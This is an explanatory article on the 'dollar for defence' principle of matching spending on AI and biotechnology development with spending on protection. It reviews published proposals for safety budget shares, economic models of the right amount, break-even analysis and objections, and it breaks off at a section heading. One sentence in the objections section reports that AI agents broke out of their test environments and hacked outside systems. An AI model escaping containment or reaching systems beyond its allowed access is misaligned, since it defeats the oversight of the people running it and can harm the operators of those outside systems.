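# The "dollar for defence" principle: matching spending on new technology with equal spending on protection

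## What the principle asks for and who has proposed it

The "dollar for defence" principle is a proposed budgeting rule that whoever spends a dollar developing a powerful new technology should also spend a dollar on protection against its harms. The usual examples are artificial intelligence and biotechnology. In both fields, research that helps doctors and firms can also help an attacker or cause serious harm by accident, and most of the people who would suffer had no say in the research budget.

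Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on AI research, including university grants, a national computing centre and contracts for better models. The rule would require it to spend another $1 billion a year on protection, for a total of $2 billion. The same arithmetic applies to biotechnology, though the money would buy different things. But if the finance ministry will provide only $1 billion in total, each side gets $500 million, and the research programme loses half its money. The wording "match every dollar" doesn't specify whether the protection money is added to the research budget or taken out of it, which is probably the first thing the ministry will ask.

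Development spending here means money spent on creating or improving a technology's useful abilities. Protection spending means money spent on preventing, detecting, withstanding or repairing the harms the technology makes possible. A rule's matching ratio is the number of dollars of protection spending it requires for each dollar of development spending, and the "dollar for defence" principle sets this ratio at one.

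In AI, much of the available protection is research and testing. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call for funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model instead of judging it only by its answers. They also want funding for tests that check a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before its developer releases it, and for tools that detect AI-enabled influence campaigns and cyberattacks.

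The biological list includes more hardware and public services. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences. This matters because researchers have already assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from ordered fragments for about $100,000, according to *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh that the Australian Treasury published. Cities can monitor wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, and manufacturers can keep vaccine platforms ready to adapt to a new one. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) divide the field into prevention, detection, attribution (tracing an attack to whoever made it), readiness and response, and resilience. Much of this work isn't research, so a rule that counts only research budgets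 would miss a good part of what protects people from disease.

### A budget rule, a fixed share or a slogan

People who want protection to keep up with development can mean quite different things by it, and the sums differ several times over.

Taken literally, the principle is a budget rule that requires a government to spend as much on protection as it does on new technology. An auditor can check whether the government has complied by adding up each kind of spending and comparing the totals.

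A fixed share is a set percentage of a programme's budget reserved for one purpose, here safety. The best-known AI proposals take this form, with percentages well under half. Shares and matching ratios are easy to confuse, because a share is a fraction of the whole budget while a matching ratio compares its two parts. If *s* is the share for protection and everything else is development, then

matching ratio = *s* / (1 − *s*).

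If one third of the total budget goes to protection, the ratio of protection to development spending is 0.5, or fifty cents of protection for each development dollar. A 20 per cent share gives a ratio of 0.25. Only a 50 per cent share meets the principle literally. On a fixed budget of $1 billion, a one-third share provides about $333 million for protection and leaves about $667 million for development. If the government keeps the full $1 billion for development, a one-third share requires $500 million for protection and a total budget of $1.5 billion.

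The principle can also be read as a slogan meaning "much more than now". Leigh's lecture is close to this reading. He said that social welfare requires "much more investment" in defensive capacity, but did not specify how much. The slogan has some force because present effort is low. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, though publications are a rough proxy for money. A funder who raised the safety share of its grants from 2 to 10 per cent would easily satisfy the slogan, but its matching ratio would still be only about 0.11. People can agree on the slogan before they have settled any definitions. That is useful in a speech but a problem in a statute, because nobody can tell when a government has complied.

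### Who has proposed what

Nobody appears to have established who first used the phrase "dollar for defence" in this sense. Leigh is a plausible candidate because he has written about catastrophic risk for years, but he makes different arguments. His lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026 is about why dangerous capability tends to outrun defence, and it contains neither the phrase nor a ratio. Neither appears in a radio interview he gave that day, which the Australian Treasury published as *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026). There he spoke of building "the guardrails before you build the highway", which is a point about order and is compatible with spending little on guardrails. In *What's the worst that could happen?*, a Lowy Institute piece summarising his 2021 book, he recommended particular safeguards, including tighter security for DNA synthesis,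 but named no budget share.

The numbers come from other sources, mostly from October 2023. On 24 October, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reported the first version of a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which called for at least one third of AI research and development funding to go to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024 with the same figure, which applies to both major technology companies and public funders.

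That call is for at least one third of the AI research and development budget to go to safety, a share it describes as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the other two thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities, which is a loose use of "comparable". The description fits better if funders treat one third as a minimum and go well above it, or if a sizeable part of the budget goes to neither safety nor capabilities. If safety, capabilities and everything else each got a third, the proposal would be dollar for dollar.

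The third would also fund more than the word "safety" might suggest. The paper's list includes interpretability and testing for dangerous abilities, but also methods to reduce bias and to reflect the values of the many populations AI will affect. A company could fairly argue that its work on discrimination counts towards the total. Limiting the money to preventing catastrophes would require a narrower rule.

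A second call appeared on 31 October 2023, after scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, includes the full statement. The signatories asked leading AI developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", which probably means the same proportion of a government's own AI research budget, though the statement doesn't specify this. The English version asks developers to spend the third on "AI safety", while the Chinese version specifies AI safety *research*. Under the English wording,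 a company could count a good deal of routine security and compliance work towards the third.

These two calls are weaker evidence for one third than they look. Six people put their names to both: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and Gillian Hadfield. Neither text includes a calculation of the figure. The argument in each is that the stakes are very high and the research problems are unsolved, which supports a large increase but would support a quarter or a half about as well.

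Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested a lower share. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he proposed that companies at the frontier spend at least 20 per cent of their research and development budgets on protection. OpenAI made a separate pledge the same year, for 20 per cent of its computing power.

Computing power, or compute, has since become a common unit for such proposals. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from November 2026, proposes a share that takes effect at a set level of capability and then rises. ECI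 is an index on which the research group Epoch AI rates models, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 per cent is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs that, according to ptd, nuclear plants often spend on safety. The analogy is loose, because reactor builders mostly pay for equipment that engineers already know how to make. And ptd calls the figure "obviously, not enough" but offers it as a precedent that companies might accept.

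Converting compute shares into a matching ratio takes extra care, because labs also use compute to serve customers. Gan's model divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If customers use half and safety research uses a quarter, capability research gets the remaining quarter, so a "25 per cent" rule produces equal spending on safety and capability, a ratio of one. The last column below assumes no compute goes to customers or other uses, so it gives the lowest ratio each share could imply.

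| Proposal | Date | Share for safety | Applied to | Matching ratio if all the rest is development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal "dollar for defence" | origin unknown | half | all spending on the technology | 1 |
| Bengio and colleagues | October 2023, unchanged in May 2024 | at least one third | AI research budgets of major companies and public funders | 0.5 |
| Ditchley statement, published by CHAI | October 2023 | at least one third | leading developers' AI research budgets, with governments to fund in the same proportion | 0.5 |
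| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | 2023 | at least 20 per cent | research budgets of frontier companies | 0.25 |
| ptd | November 2026 | 25 per cent, then rising | AI companies' compute, by 205 ECI points | 0.33 |

All of the proposals that include a specific figure concern AI. Biotechnology sources that argue for more protection tend to list things to build without giving a percentage.

### Differential technology development and defensive acceleration

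These proposals draw on two ideas about which technologies to speed up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the older one, differential technology development, in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He started from the premise that if a technology is feasible and commercially attractive, somebody will probably build it whatever anyone else decides. Governments and funders can still influence how fast it arrives and what arrives before it. He concluded that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

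The order in which technologies are invented matters even if they all get invented eventually. Suppose that by 2040 there will be both a cheap method of designing new pathogens and a system that can produce vaccines against them within weeks. If the vaccine system comes first, the world can cope with the pathogen method when it arrives, but if it comes five years after the pathogen method, attackers have five years in which there is no good defence against them.

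A matching rule is one crude way to act on Bostrom's idea, and in some cases it works against it. If a government cancels a $100 million line of research because the results look too dangerous, it is doing what Bostrom recommends. But under a one-to-one rule, the amount it must spend on protection also falls by $100 million, even though existing technologies are as dangerous as before. Drafters could avoid this by setting a minimum for protection spending.

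Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in a November 2023 essay. Bostrom's idea involves slowing some technologies and speeding up others, while Buterin focuses mainly on quickly building those that favour defenders. Part of the appeal is political. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange writes that restrictions on AI are unpalatable at best, and that many people turn to defensive acceleration as the alternative. He thinks it may be the most important strategy available against extreme AI risks, but complains that hardly anyone has offered more than slogans. His essay breaks the strategy into three steps: choosing a strategically important field, developing the technologies in it that favour defence before the others, and making sure that working defenders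 can and do use the results.

Choosing the right defensive technologies is harder in biology than it sounds. Drawing on work from the research organisation RAND, Moulange describes a field that favours attackers. Pathogens copy themselves, but vaccines have to be manufactured and distributed, and one vial of a deadly pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. Defenders have to prepare for all of the more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans, while an attacker can pick one. Attackers can also keep trying until someone stops them, and a single success may be enough to start a pandemic. Defenders do have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open.

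On this account, a tool that helps both sides equally leaves the attackers ahead. Moulange's example is AI-based protein design, which improves vaccines and could improve pathogens about as easily. Under a matching rule, a ministry might well count a protein-design grant as protection spending because the application mentioned vaccines. Moulange would instead fund microbial forensics, which includes methods for showing that someone engineered a pathogen and for tracing it to a region or even a laboratory. According to the essay, these methods have no offensive use. That may be too generous, since an attacker who obtained the software could revise a design until it passed as natural. Even so, microbial forensics favours defence much more clearly than protein design does.

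Moulange uses two questions to sort technologies before anyone has built them. Both come from Jason Matheny, who has led RAND and the American intelligence agencies' research arm. The first is how long a rival major power would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it. The second is how long a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s would need.

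## Deciding whether more protection is worth paying for

A matching rule is meant to raise total spending on protection, so it needs an argument that current spending is too low. Economists have offered two such arguments. The first is that whoever pays for protection gets only a small part of the benefit, and so buys too little of it. The second is based on comparing the monetary value of the lives at risk with the cost of protecting them. The first can be right even if the second fails, for instance if nobody knows how to turn more money into more safety.

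### Why protection may be underprovided

In the 2026 lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh put the incentive argument into a small model. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe (for Leigh, human extinction), *A* the stock of dangerous capability and *D* the stock of defensive capacity. Then

*p* = *f*(*A*, *D*),

where *p* rises with *A* and falls with *D*. In AI, *A* includes more powerful and more autonomous models, and *D* includes testing, monitoring and institutions willing to delay a release. In biology, cheaper DNA synthesis adds to *A*, while rapid diagnostics and adaptable vaccine platforms add to *D*. Extra effort on safety, *M*, can work through either stock:

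d*p*/d*M* = (∂*p*/∂*A*)(∂*A*/∂*M*) + (∂*p*/∂*D*)(∂*D*/∂*M*).

The first term is restraint, such as screening DNA orders, and the second is building defences. Both are negative, so each lowers *p*.

Companies and states have less incentive to add to *D* than to *A*, because most of the gains from *D* go to rivals, foreigners and people not yet born. A company that adds to *A* can sell the result, and a state that does so may get a military advantage. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which only $4 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. Society gains five times the cost of the test, but the developer loses $6 million by running it. The other $46 million is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

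Governments also have an incentive to let others pay, because a lower chance of extinction benefits every country whether or not it contributed. Australia has about 0.33 per cent of the world's people. If a $1 billion programme were worth $100 billion to the world and the gains followed population, Australians would receive about $330 million, and a government that counted only its own citizens would refuse to fund the programme alone. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the population, would receive about $4 billion and should fund it even if no other country did. Free-riding therefore explains low spending by small countries better than low spending by large ones.

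For large countries, Leigh's point about the politics of prevention probably matters more. Voters can see a government's response to a crisis, but not a pandemic it prevented. Despite warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity when Covid arrived in early 2020. Governments may be neglecting protection against AI risks in the same way. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the American government's unit for assessing new AI systems as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reports that the unit has stopped publishing its research.

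Meanwhile *A* tends to grow even if nobody decides to increase it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND framework in which the cost of reproducing a capability falls after a frontier developer first demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve. More and more actors then find the capability worth acquiring, including some whom governments want to keep away from it.

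Leigh's model gives good reason to expect too little protection, but it has no numbers, so the shortfall could be 10 per cent or a factor of a hundred. Restraint might close part of the shortfall at little cost to any budget.

### Jones's estimate of what the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which regulators already use for road safety and air pollution. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If a typical person would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, a thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly that figure.

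At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's American GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and real spending removes only some of it. Jones uses Covid as a benchmark, since Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones admits there is little sense that 4 per cent was the right amount.

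The model has one typical person dividing income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The person values only their own remaining life. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here η is how well spending works, measured as the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more. The risk itself is δ, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's back-of-the-envelope calculation goes like this:

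1. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, and $10 million divided by $56,000 is roughly 180, so *v* = 180.
2. Jones takes 1 per cent as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over the next two decades, so δ = 0.01.
3. Jones thinks it plausible that spending 1 per cent more would cut the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its level, so η = 0.01.
4. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. Solving for *s* gives 0.018 / 1.018, or just under 1.8 per cent of income.

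The full model assumes diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline, the chance of extinction at the end of ten years is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying the other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Leigh's lecture gives "above 8 per cent" as the baseline result, but that figure is the average over the simulations.

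### An apparent error in the published figures

These percentages look much too high, because the model seems to include the cost of only one year of spending, although the plan requires ten. In the baseline case, spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. Jones reports that the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent in return. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so a selfish person would turn the plan down.

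The back-of-the-envelope calculation has the same problem. Someone who follows it spends about $1,000 a year on reducing the risk. Spending 1 per cent more costs another $10 and lowers the risk by one in a million, which is worth $10. That balances if the person pays once. Kept up for ten years, the extra payments come to $100 and still buy a $10 benefit. With all ten years counted, the answer is about 0.18 per cent of income a year, a tenth of Jones's figure. (The opening argument about $100,000 per person avoids the mistake, since it does divide the total by the number of years.)

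The table shows the results of the March 2025 version of the full model if the cost covers all ten years and everything else stays as Jones set it.

| Assumptions | Jones's optimum, share of GDP a year | Optimum with ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1 per cent risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2 per cent | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
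| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2% | 0 |
| Baseline, plus one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |
| Risk of 5 per cent | not reported | about 8% |

Under the corrected calculation, spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. By a rough calculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only about one in six of Jones's main simulations, compared with two in three in the paper. In the version where the risk can be as high as 10 per cent, the share would be about half.

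So the claim that at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most scenarios isn't safe to use in a budget submission. Large spending is still justified if the risk is several per cent, as many specialists believe. In the survey of AI researchers that both Jones and Leigh cite, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. But the question covered the long run and included permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so the figures can't be applied directly to a ten-year risk of death.

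The result depends just as heavily on how much the spending reduces risk, and Jones has no data on that. The baseline assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove a quarter of the total risk. Someone who thinks a well-run research programme could do that for $290 billion would find the first few billion dollars easily worth spending, even if the risk were 1 per cent.

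### RAND's break-even approach

Break-even analysis takes a programme's cost and works out how much good the programme would have to do to be worth it, rather than estimating its actual benefit. RAND describes a report it published in October 2025 as an inquiry into what must be true for AI protection to justify its expense. A RAND study from March 2026 applied the method to a national investment of $10 billion in research on AI trustworthiness, safety and security. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, the study examines whether such an investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

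*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. So $10 billion would be about three years of that federal spending, but less than a tenth of one year's private investment and about 0.03 per cent of US GDP.

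The condition for breaking even is

reduction in probability × loss if it happens = cost of the programme.

At Jones's value of $10 million per life, used here in place of RAND's own inputs, the loss if everyone in the United States died would be $3.4 quadrillion (340 million × $10 million). Dividing $10 billion by that loss gives a target of about 3 in a million. Smaller harms give much higher targets.

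| Harm prevented | Assumed loss | What $10 billion would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Death of everyone in the United States | $3.4 quadrillion | lower the probability by 3 in a million |
| A disaster with Covid's American death toll, 1.3 million | $13 trillion | lower the probability by 0.08 percentage points |
| AI accidents costing $1 billion each | $1 billion each | prevent ten of them |

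On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 1.2 in a million, less than half of the three in a million needed to justify the spending. But an AI system that killed every American would presumably kill everyone else too. If the calculation values the lives of people in the rest of the world at even $1 million each, the required reduction falls to about 0.9 in a million and the programme is justified. A government that counts only its own citizens' lives may therefore reject a programme that is worth its cost to the world as a whole. This is Leigh's free-riding problem again, this time for a large country.

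Ordinary accidents are easier to reason about because they leave records. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of the economy, much as the sociologist Charles Perrow expected accidents in any complex and tightly connected system. Jackson and a colleague had earlier described plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to more than a billion. If incidents at the top of that range became common, preventing ten of them would be a modest aim. The $10 billion could then pay for itself without any assumption about extinction, and an auditor could roughly check whether it had.

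### Objections to spending more

Many people first object that the probabilities are guesses. Insurers can price house fires because long records put the annual chance of one at about 1 in 300. There are no comparable records for the disasters that worry Leigh, whose lecture cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths in total. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls the existential risks of AI speculative and accuses technologists of using them, along with talk of an arms race, to discard the strict safety thresholds of the nuclear era. This criticism is a reason not to let AI companies supply the probabilities, but it isn't really a case against paying for protection, since enforcing nuclear-style thresholds would also be expensive.

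Institutions already put prices on events with almost no track record. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would produce a figure that others could criticise, which is better than having none, though pricing an event doesn't make its probability known.

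Jones responds by trying a wide range of guesses. This helps only so much, because the range is itself a guess, and raising its upper end from 2 to 10 per cent lifted the average optimal spending from 8.1 to 20.7 per cent of GDP. Break-even analysis deals with the objection better, because a minister only has to decide whether the programme could plausibly lower the risk by a few in a million, not whether the risk is 1 per cent or 5. But somebody still has to judge whether the programme would work, and the evidence on that is no better than the evidence on the risk. Leigh argues that uncertainty is a reason to do more, since nobody can learn from an extinction and try again. This is a persuasive point about the danger, but it doesn't help anyone work out which defences are effective.

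The next objection is that companies already have commercial reasons to make their products safe. This is partly true. Jackson argues that firms and countries that handle AI accidents well will keep more of the technology's benefits and may overtake faster rivals. Matheny warned in testimony to Congress that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, just as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. Customers' trust is also worth money. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites polling in which only 32 per cent of Americans trusted AI.

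These incentives are strongest for failures that a customer notices, such as a coding assistant that deletes a database. They are weaker for rare disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a $50 billion company causes $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose $50 billion and other people bear the rest. A firm may also decide against protecting itself because failures at connected firms could harm it anyway, according to earlier work on infrastructure that Jackson quotes. Business coalitions can partly solve this problem.

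Recent experience with AI safeguards isn't reassuring. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (September 2026) cites cases from that summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems. It concludes that voluntary commitments by the labs are a start but that safety will require enforceable standards.

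Jones mentions "huge externalities" in the AI labs' decisions but leaves the policy response for later work. The model's starting risk is the risk if nobody spends anything on protection, so its optimum is a total that includes whatever companies already spend. A government that read Jones's percentages as the amount to add from public funds would count the private spending twice.

Public money may also replace private money. If the government puts $10 billion into safety research and companies respond by cutting their own spending by $4 billion, protection rises by only $6 billion. The companies keep the other $4 billion, so society hasn't lost it, but taxpayers have paid for work that shareholders would have funded. If the companies spend the savings on more powerful models, *A* rises along with *D*.

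Supporters of public funding reply that government research tends to draw in private money. ARI, an advocacy group, says that the National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. FAS's *Trust Issues* makes a similar point about AI: much of the early work took place in academic labs with mostly federal funding, and it laid the foundation for modern machine learning. Both examples concern research that led to products. A company that can sell a drug based on public science has a reason to add its own money, but a company that gets free safety testing from the state may well close its own testing team. Jones's paper doesn't consider this. An analyst can allow for it in a break-even calculation by counting only the net increase in protection. If $10 billion of public spending adds only $6 billion of protection overall, each dollar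 of added protection has to do two thirds more good to break even.

The hardest objection is that slower development also leads to deaths. Technology Policy Institute's *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) says regulators should weigh any restriction on AI against the benefits it might prevent. Suppose AI would produce a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. A one-year delay would then lead to 10,000 deaths, a loss of $100 billion at the value Jones uses, which is ten times the cost of the RAND programme. Jones's 2025 paper can't answer this objection because it takes the arrival of AI as given. Jones's 2024 paper gives the objection some support, finding that if AI reduces mortality, people should be willing to accept relatively large risks to get it.

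But protection spending doesn't have to delay anything. Taxes can pay for wastewater monitoring or vaccine factories without slowing AI research. Inside an AI lab, whether protection causes delay depends on where the resources come from. Gan compares taking extra computing power for safety research from capability research with taking it from customers. The first makes new abilities arrive later, while the second leaves those dates unchanged but gives customers less service. In Gan's baseline, safety work using computing power taken from customers, most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent where the starting risk is lower. These figures are outputs of a model with assumed inputs, not forecasts. The finding that applies beyond the model is that taking computing power from capability research as well improved the result by less than one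 percentage point.

Sometimes the purpose is to delay development, and then someone has to justify the harm the delay causes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow its frontier research without losing its lead, because its lasting advantage over China is having about nine times the computing power, while its lead in research is only a few months. Parrack takes the safety case for slowing as given and wants companies to keep deploying AI in the meantime. This argument addresses the fear of losing a race, but not the harm to patients who would wait longer for a treatment. How far to hold back development to pay for protection depends on the ratio of spending between the two.

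The last objection is that people take more risk when they feel protected. A lab with a well-funded safety team may release models it would otherwise have held back, and a government with good vaccine platforms may permit more dangerous virus research. Suppose better safeguards cut the risk from each release by 20 per cent, and the lab responds by making 25 per cent more releases. Total risk is then unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), though the public may still gain from the extra releases if they are useful. In Leigh's terms, the rise in *D* has caused a rise in *A* that cancels it. Jones's model leaves this out, since it treats the starting risk as fixed and assumes that spending can only reduce it. A break-even test can include it if the analyst estimates the fall in total risk after the lab has reacted, but that requires evidence on how labs change their release decisions when their safety budgets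 grow.

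## Setting the ratio

A government that has decided to pay for more protection still has to choose how much to spend. Neither the principle's ratio of one nor the one-third share proposed for AI rests on a calculation, but two methods can show what would have to be true for either to be right. The first estimates how much each kind of spending adds to a programme's value. The second estimates how much a dollar of research helps attackers and how much it costs to cancel that help. The two methods can give very different answers for the same programme.

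### When an equal split is best

Suppose the value of a programme depends both on how capable the technology is and on how well people can protect themselves from it. Economists often write this kind of relationship as

*V* = *A*ᵃ × *D*ᵇ,

where *A* is development spending and *D* is protection spending. (Leigh's model used the same letters for stocks of dangerous and defensive capability.) The exponents *a* and *b* measure how much each kind of spending matters. If *b* is 0.1, spending 1 per cent more on protection makes the programme about 0.1 per cent more valuable.

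If the total budget can't grow, every dollar for protection has to come out of development. Moving one dollar adds about *bV*/*D* to the programme's value and removes about *aV*/*A*. The ministry should keep moving money until these are equal, which happens when

*D* / *A* = *b* / *a*.

So an equal split is best only if *a* and *b* are equal. A programme with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 should spend about 11 cents on protection for each dollar it spends on development. The one-third share is right if development matters twice as much as protection.

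The answer changes if the government doesn't control development spending, as in AI, where companies pay for most of the research. The government can then choose only protection spending, *D*, and should increase it until the last dollar adds just one dollar of value. In this model, that happens when *D* = *b* × *V*. With *b* = 0.1, a $1 billion research programme that produces $4 billion of value justifies $400 million of protection, a ratio of 0.4. If it produces $10 billion of value, it justifies $1 billion of protection, and one-to-one is correct. The research budget is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the right amount of protection.

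Nobody appears to have measured *a* or *b* for AI or biotechnology. The formula also implies that a programme with no protection spending is worth nothing, however harmless it is, and on a fixed budget it gives the same ratio for a $1 million grant and a $100 billion programme. It is still useful in an argument because it shows that anyone who wants an equal split of a fixed budget must accept that 1 per cent more protection would add as much value as 1 per cent more development.

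### What attackers gain from development

A ministry that worries mainly about attackers can put them into the calculation directly. Suppose each dollar of development spending also gives attackers the equivalent of *s* dollars, through published methods, stolen files or products that anyone can buy. (Here *s* no longer stands for a budget share.) Let *k* be the cost-exchange ratio, the number of dollars a defender must spend to cancel one dollar of an attacker's spending. To cancel everything attackers gain, the government needs

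*D* / *A* = *k* × *s*.

Two invented cases show how much the right ratio can vary. In the first, a $1 billion programme gives attackers the equivalent of 1 per cent of its cost, or $10 million. If cancelling each of those dollars costs $10, the government needs $100 million of protection, a ratio of 0.1. In the second, a $1 billion programme gives attackers 5 per cent, or $50 million, and cancelling each dollar costs $100. The government then needs $5 billion of protection, a ratio of 5. One-to-one is right only when *k* equals 1/*s*, for instance if attackers gain 1 per cent and each dollar costs $100 to cancel.

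Even defining *s* is hard. Every attacker can use a published method at the same time, so if 20 groups each gain the equivalent of 1 per cent of a programme's cost, *s* is 0.2. Defenders gain from research too. If each development dollar gives them the equivalent of *g* dollars of free protection, the requirement falls to (*k* × *s*) − *g*. In the case where the ratio was 0.1, a *g* of 0.1 would remove the need for matching money.

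Reducing *s* may also cost less than paying for its consequences. Suppose that in the $5 billion case, better security at the laboratory would cut the attackers' gain from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Cancelling that gain would then cost $1 billion instead of $5 billion, so the security is worth buying at any price below $4 billion. A drafter who estimates *k* × *s* before considering security will probably set the ratio too high.

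The formula leaves out harm that involves no attacker, such as a laboratory leak or an AI system that fails by itself. A ministry has to estimate this harm separately and add it.

### Matching the expected loss instead

Companies face a similar problem when they set their cybersecurity budgets. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the best-known answer in 2002, which bases the budget on expected loss rather than development spending. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) gives the popular version, that a firm shouldn't spend more than 37 per cent of an expected loss.

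The number comes from a short calculation. Let *L* be the expected loss with no extra security, and suppose each dollar removes the same fraction *c* of whatever risk is left. After the firm spends *z* dollars, its expected loss is *L* × e^(−*cz*). It should stop when another dollar removes exactly a dollar of expected loss, which happens when

*z* / *L* = ln(*cL*) / (*cL*).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 36.8 per cent, when *cL* equals e (about 2.718). In that case a firm with an expected loss of $10 million would spend about $3.7 million on security and still expect to lose about $3.7 million. The firm should spend less if security works better than this, because a smaller budget is enough, and also if it works worse, because the money does too little good.

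Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 per cent limit for two classes of risk and left open whether it holds more widely. In a 2006 paper, Jan Willemson constructed a case that meets their conditions but needs up to 50 per cent. With slightly looser conditions, the figure can come close to 100 per cent. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the limit holds if no extra dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

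The limit does not always hold. Suppose a firm expects to lose $10 million through nine identical holes in its system, and each hole costs $1 million to close. Closing one saves about $1.1 million, so the firm should close all nine, at a cost of 90 per cent of the expected loss. Each closure removes a larger share of the remaining risk, from a ninth for the first hole to all of it for the last. Protection that works only once it is nearly complete has this pattern, and disease eradication may be an example.

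Where the limit holds, the maximum ratio of security to development spending varies widely, because development spending is at best a rough sign of how much harm is possible. A company that spends $1 billion developing a product with an expected loss of $100 million should spend at most $37 million on security, a ratio of 0.037. A laboratory that spends $10 million on a virus experiment with an expected loss of $1 billion could justify up to $370 million, a ratio of 37. Jones's total for AI also depends on the risk and the value of the lives at stake, not on the size of research budgets.

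Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent figure is based only on a firm's own losses, while a government has to count everyone's. It is also a ceiling, so a firm that always spends 37 per cent of its expected loss will usually spend too much.

### Missile defence and the next dollar

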